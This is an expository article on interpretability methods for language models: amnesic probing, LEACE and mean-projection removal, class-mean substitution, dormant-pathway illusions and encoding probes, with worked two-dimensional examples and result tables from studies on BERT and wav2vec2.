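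Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a page of project documentation, calls such features "decodable but causally inert". Almost any property of a text helps a large language model predict some token somewhere, so an experiment can test the narrower question of whether the model uses the property at a given layer for a given output.

### Removing the property

One test is to delete the property from the activations and see whether the model's predictions get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT's word predictions. The procedure has six steps.

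1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the direction w that the classifier relies on, by replacing each activation h with h − (w·h)w/|w|². With several classes, delete one direction for each.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and delete its directions as well. Repeat until a new classifier scores within one point of always choosing the commonest class.
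4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and measure how often it predicts the correct word.
5. Delete the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare the damage.
6. Append the true label to the edited activations, retrain the output layer, and check whether word prediction recovers.

Deleting random directions shows how much harm any deletion of that size does. Appending the true label tests whether losing the property can explain the damage. In the results below, the researchers edited the last layer, and BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it scored 94% without the edit.

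| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest class) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
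| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting them did no harm when BERT could see the word. When the word was hidden, BERT normally scored 57.7%. Deleting phrase starts lowered that score by 0.6 points more than deleting random directions did, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.1 points more. BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from its context.

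Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties. The rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09 (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with six properties a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The number of deleted directions also ranged from 22 to 738, and deleting more directions does more harm whatever they encode. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

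With the word hidden, deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, while deleting random directions left it at 84%. The model began to predict "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times afterwards. One would expect these mistakes if the model had been using part of speech to choose between kinds of words.

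### Why a probe's direction is a poor one to delete

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30. The method needs to delete so many because the direction that best predicts a property often differs from the direction along which the property changes the activations.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a statement's activation shifts by (1, 0) if the statement is true and by (−1, 0) if it is false. The statement's formality adds n(1, 1), where n has a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to truth. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

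The class means differ by d = (2, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4 because formality raises or lowers them together. If the noise and the formality are Gaussian, a logistic probe trained on plenty of data has weights C⁻¹d, where C is the covariance within the classes. These weights are (1.11, −0.89), which is 39° away from the mean difference.

| | Difference of class means | Logistic probe |
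|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1.11, −0.89) |
| Accuracy as a probe | 67% | 77% |
| Accuracy of a new probe after deleting the direction | 50% | 58% |

The logistic probe is more accurate because it uses the second number to estimate the formality and subtracts most of it. But deleting the logistic probe's direction leaves the class means different, so a new probe can still beat chance. Deleting the mean difference makes the class means equal, so by the LEACE theorem a linear probe has nothing left that it could use to reduce its loss.

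With real activations, a method guided by probes has to repeat the deletion many times. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it with two methods based on class means. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the mean of that class to the mean of all the others. LEACE changes the activations as little as it can while making the class means equal. Both needed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties tested, where the iterative method needed 779, 765 and 240. These are BERT's scores on word prediction, again starting from 94.1%:

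| What the researchers deleted | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative probe directions | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

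With the iterative method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the probe's directions for two of the three properties, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. In the original study, removing the probe's directions had lowered accuracy more for all three. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to random variation in the number of iterations. Results from their other two methods are much clearer, and suggest that most of the original fall in accuracy for dependency and fine part of speech came from damage to other information. The published figures come from single runs, although the researchers say that repeated runs gave similar results.

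The random control is less strict than it looks because it removes much less of the activations than mean projection does. Mean projection left activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.91 to the originals, so it removed roughly 17% to 36% of their squared length. Deleting 45 random directions out of 768 removes about 6%. A fairer comparison would delete random directions until the same share of squared length is gone, or use the class means of shuffled labels.

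### When removal implicates the wrong property

A more serious objection is that the deleted directions may partly encode another property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a maximum-margin probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the property's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. If the correlated feature helps separate the examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the maximum-margin probe always uses it.

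Class means have a similar problem. In a variation of the earlier example, the first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second is 1 for formal statements and −1 for informal ones. If 90% of the true statements are formal and 90% of the false ones are informal, the class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). The difference between them lies 39° from the axis for truth, while the direction of a logistic probe, with weights of (8, 2.2), lies 15° from that axis.

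Suppose the model's output depends only on formality, which it reads from the sign of the second number, x₂. Before the removal, the output is always right. Removing the mean-difference direction for truth replaces x₂ with 0.61x₂ − 0.49x₁, and the output is then right only 72% of the time. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses truth.

Appending the true label would not reveal the mistake. A retrained output layer can use that label and what is left of the activation to predict the formality with over 99% accuracy. This recovery would seem to confirm that the model had relied on whether the statement was true.

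Deleting the logistic probe's direction is no safer if the experimenter repeats the procedure. The first deletion doesn't harm the output, but formality still predicts truth with 90% accuracy, so a second probe will learn to use formality. Deleting that probe's direction too leaves no information in either dimension.

Kumar and colleagues produced the same error in real classifiers. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise contradictions between sentences and then tried to remove information about negation words such as "never". All the training examples had the same value of this property, so the classifier could not learn to use negation, and deleting it with the iterative method should have made no difference. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two sets of tweets,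 where the properties to remove were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

Methods that delete fewer directions reduce the general damage but do not solve this problem. If formality predicts truth, no method can prevent a linear probe from reading truth without also changing the information about formality in the activations. The problem can be solved by balancing the data before computing the directions, so that formal statements are equally common among true and false statements. In the example, the mean difference is then (2, 0), and the output is still always right after that direction is deleted.

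Balancing is sometimes impossible. Part of speech cannot be balanced against word identity, for example, because "the" is practically always a determiner. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend testing any removal method on a classifier that is known not to use the property. If the classifier's behaviour changes, a similar change in the model under study is not evidence that the model uses the property.

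### What linear removal leaves behind

Removal tests can also miss a property that the model uses. A linear method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can recover the property from the information that remains. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. If word prediction had not suffered, that might have been because the model rebuilt the property before using it.

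A model can use information that a linear probe detects poorly. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97. They replaced its usual linear output layer with a small neural network. The model answered about 95% of held-out problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations scored only about 20%. *Mechanistic Validity* describes high linear-probe accuracy as a necessary condition for the model to use a property, and this experiment is a counterexample.

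However, the counterexample has an unusual output layer. In an ordinary language model, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the last activation, apart from a normalising step. Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature read through a linear step must lie in the same subspace in every context. In some of their runs, the model developed a linear representation even though nothing required it. Linear removal is therefore most convincing just before the output. In earlier layers, nonlinear feed-forward steps can read features that linear removal has left in place.

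The control is to train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations and check whether linear probes succeed again in later layers. If either can still predict the property, unchanged output shows only that the model did not need the linearly readable information at that layer. Deleting the property from every later layer too makes unchanged output stronger evidence that the model does not use the property, although each deletion does more unintended damage to other information in the activations.

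### Swapping one class for another

Substituting one feature value for another is a more specific test than removing the feature. If a model uses the grammatical number of a subject, for example, changing singular to plural in the activation should make it predict "are" where it would have predicted "is". Removing the number should make the model worse, but so can many other kinds of damage. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) notes that earlier attempts to edit representations mostly removed information, or else used gradients, which are powerful but harder to control.

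The simplest version uses class means.

1. Average the activations for each class, on data that are balanced for likely confounds.
2. Take an example of class A and replace its activation h with h − μ_A + μ_B, where μ_A and μ_B are the two class means.
3. Run the rest of the model and check whether the output matches what a real example of class B would produce.
4. Repeat with a random vector of the same length, and check that outputs unrelated to the property stay the same.

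The line-break experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku worked in this way, with one mean for each character count.

Researchers often add a probe's direction to the activation instead, which can also change other properties. In the first example with truth and formality, changing a false statement into a true one requires adding (2, 0). The smallest edit that raises the logistic probe's score by the same amount is (1.22, −0.98). That equals 2.20(1, 0) − 0.98(1, 1), so it changes truth by 2.20 instead of 2 and lowers formality by about half a standard deviation. The two edits may therefore affect the model's later layers differently, even though they have the same effect on the probe's score.

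Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this choice with real true and false statements. They call the difference of class means a "mass-mean" probe, and conclude from visualisations, probing experiments and interventions that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes do. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference followed the change that truth itself makes in the activations, which may explain this result. But when formality was correlated with truth, the mean difference was further from the truth direction than the logistic probe was, so the advantage may not always hold.

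Later work mostly treats the two kinds of probe as separate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes mass-mean probes and support vector machines as based on the geometry of the representation, and logistic regression as purely statistical. This division is too sharp, because weakening the penalty in the earlier four-point example moved a logistic probe from near the mean difference to near the support vector machine's direction. Researchers who want a direction for an intervention can therefore fit logistic probes with several penalties and test how each direction affects the model's output.

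The results of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues fit Marks and Tegmark's conclusion. Directions computed from class means worked far better than the support vector machine directions used in their iterative method. But they were removing grammatical properties from BERT, so their study doesn't show which direction is best for changing whether a current language model treats a statement as true.

### Changing the output by an unused route

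Even when a substitution along a direction changes the output as expected, the model may not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can work by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". In such cases, the edited direction combines a part that tracks the property but doesn't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive.

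Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 or −1 depending on the property, but later layers don't use that number. The second number is always 0 on real text, but later layers would respond if it changed. The model gets the property from somewhere else. To test the direction (1, 1), a researcher replaces the part of the activation (1, 0) that lies along it with the corresponding part of (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1), whose second number is no longer 0, so the output changes. This makes it look as if the direction (1, 1) carried the property to the output.

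Testing the two parts separately reveals the illusion. Replacing only the first number gives (−1, 0), which has no effect because later layers ignore that number. Replacing only the second number changes nothing, since it is 0 in both activations. An edit that works only when the two parts are combined is suspect. Another check is to compare the edited activation with those the model computes from real text. Here, (0, −1) resembles none of them.

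Makelov and colleagues say that their result does not rule out this kind of intervention in general, but that researchers need further evidence that they have the right subspace. The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because it changes the output, as an optimiser would then select dormant pathways. The difference of class means is safer in this respect because a pathway that is inactive for both classes cannot separate their means. In the example, the difference is (2, 0), and the zero corresponds to the dormant pathway.

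### Predicting activations from the property

Some researchers want to know how much of the variance in an activation a property accounts for, which is a different question from whether a probe can decode the property or whether the model uses it. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of this share. Suppose one number in an activation encodes the speaker of a recording as 0.1 or −0.1 with noise of 0.01, and another encodes a speech sound as 3 or −3 with noise of 3. A probe identifies the speaker almost every time and the sound only 84% of the time, even though the speaker accounts for about 0.06% of the variance in the activation and the sound for 50%.

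In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the probe, using ridge regression to predict the activation from known features such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the words. They then leave out one group of features, refit this encoding probe and measure how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², increases on held-out data. Because the other features stay in the regression, the increase measures what the omitted group adds to them. For example, if grammatical categories could be decoded only because they correlate with certain words, leaving out the categories would make no difference when the words were still in the regression.

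The researchers tested wav2vec2, a speech model whose activations each represent a short slice of audio. At the best layer for each property, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone, or speech sound, with 70.3%, both averaged over classes. These scores do not show which property shapes the activations more, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. At every layer, leaving the phonetic features out of the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did.

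The contrast was greater in a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its upper layers, the regression without speaker labels explained almost nothing, and leaving out the phonetic features made hardly any difference. Ordinary probes could still identify phones in those layers with above-baseline accuracy. In BERT, the words and the syntactic features each made a separate contribution, so its syntactic information is not just a by-product of word identity.

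A feature's measured contribution also depends on how the experimenter represents the feature. The researchers represented each word by 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the measured contribution of words in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

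The encoding probe does not test whether the model uses a property either, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A property can account for only 0.06% of the variance and still determine the output if a later layer gives it a large weight, or it may account for half of the variance and have no effect. The small contribution of phones in the speaker-recognition model makes it plausible that the model ignores them, but only deleting or replacing them would test that.
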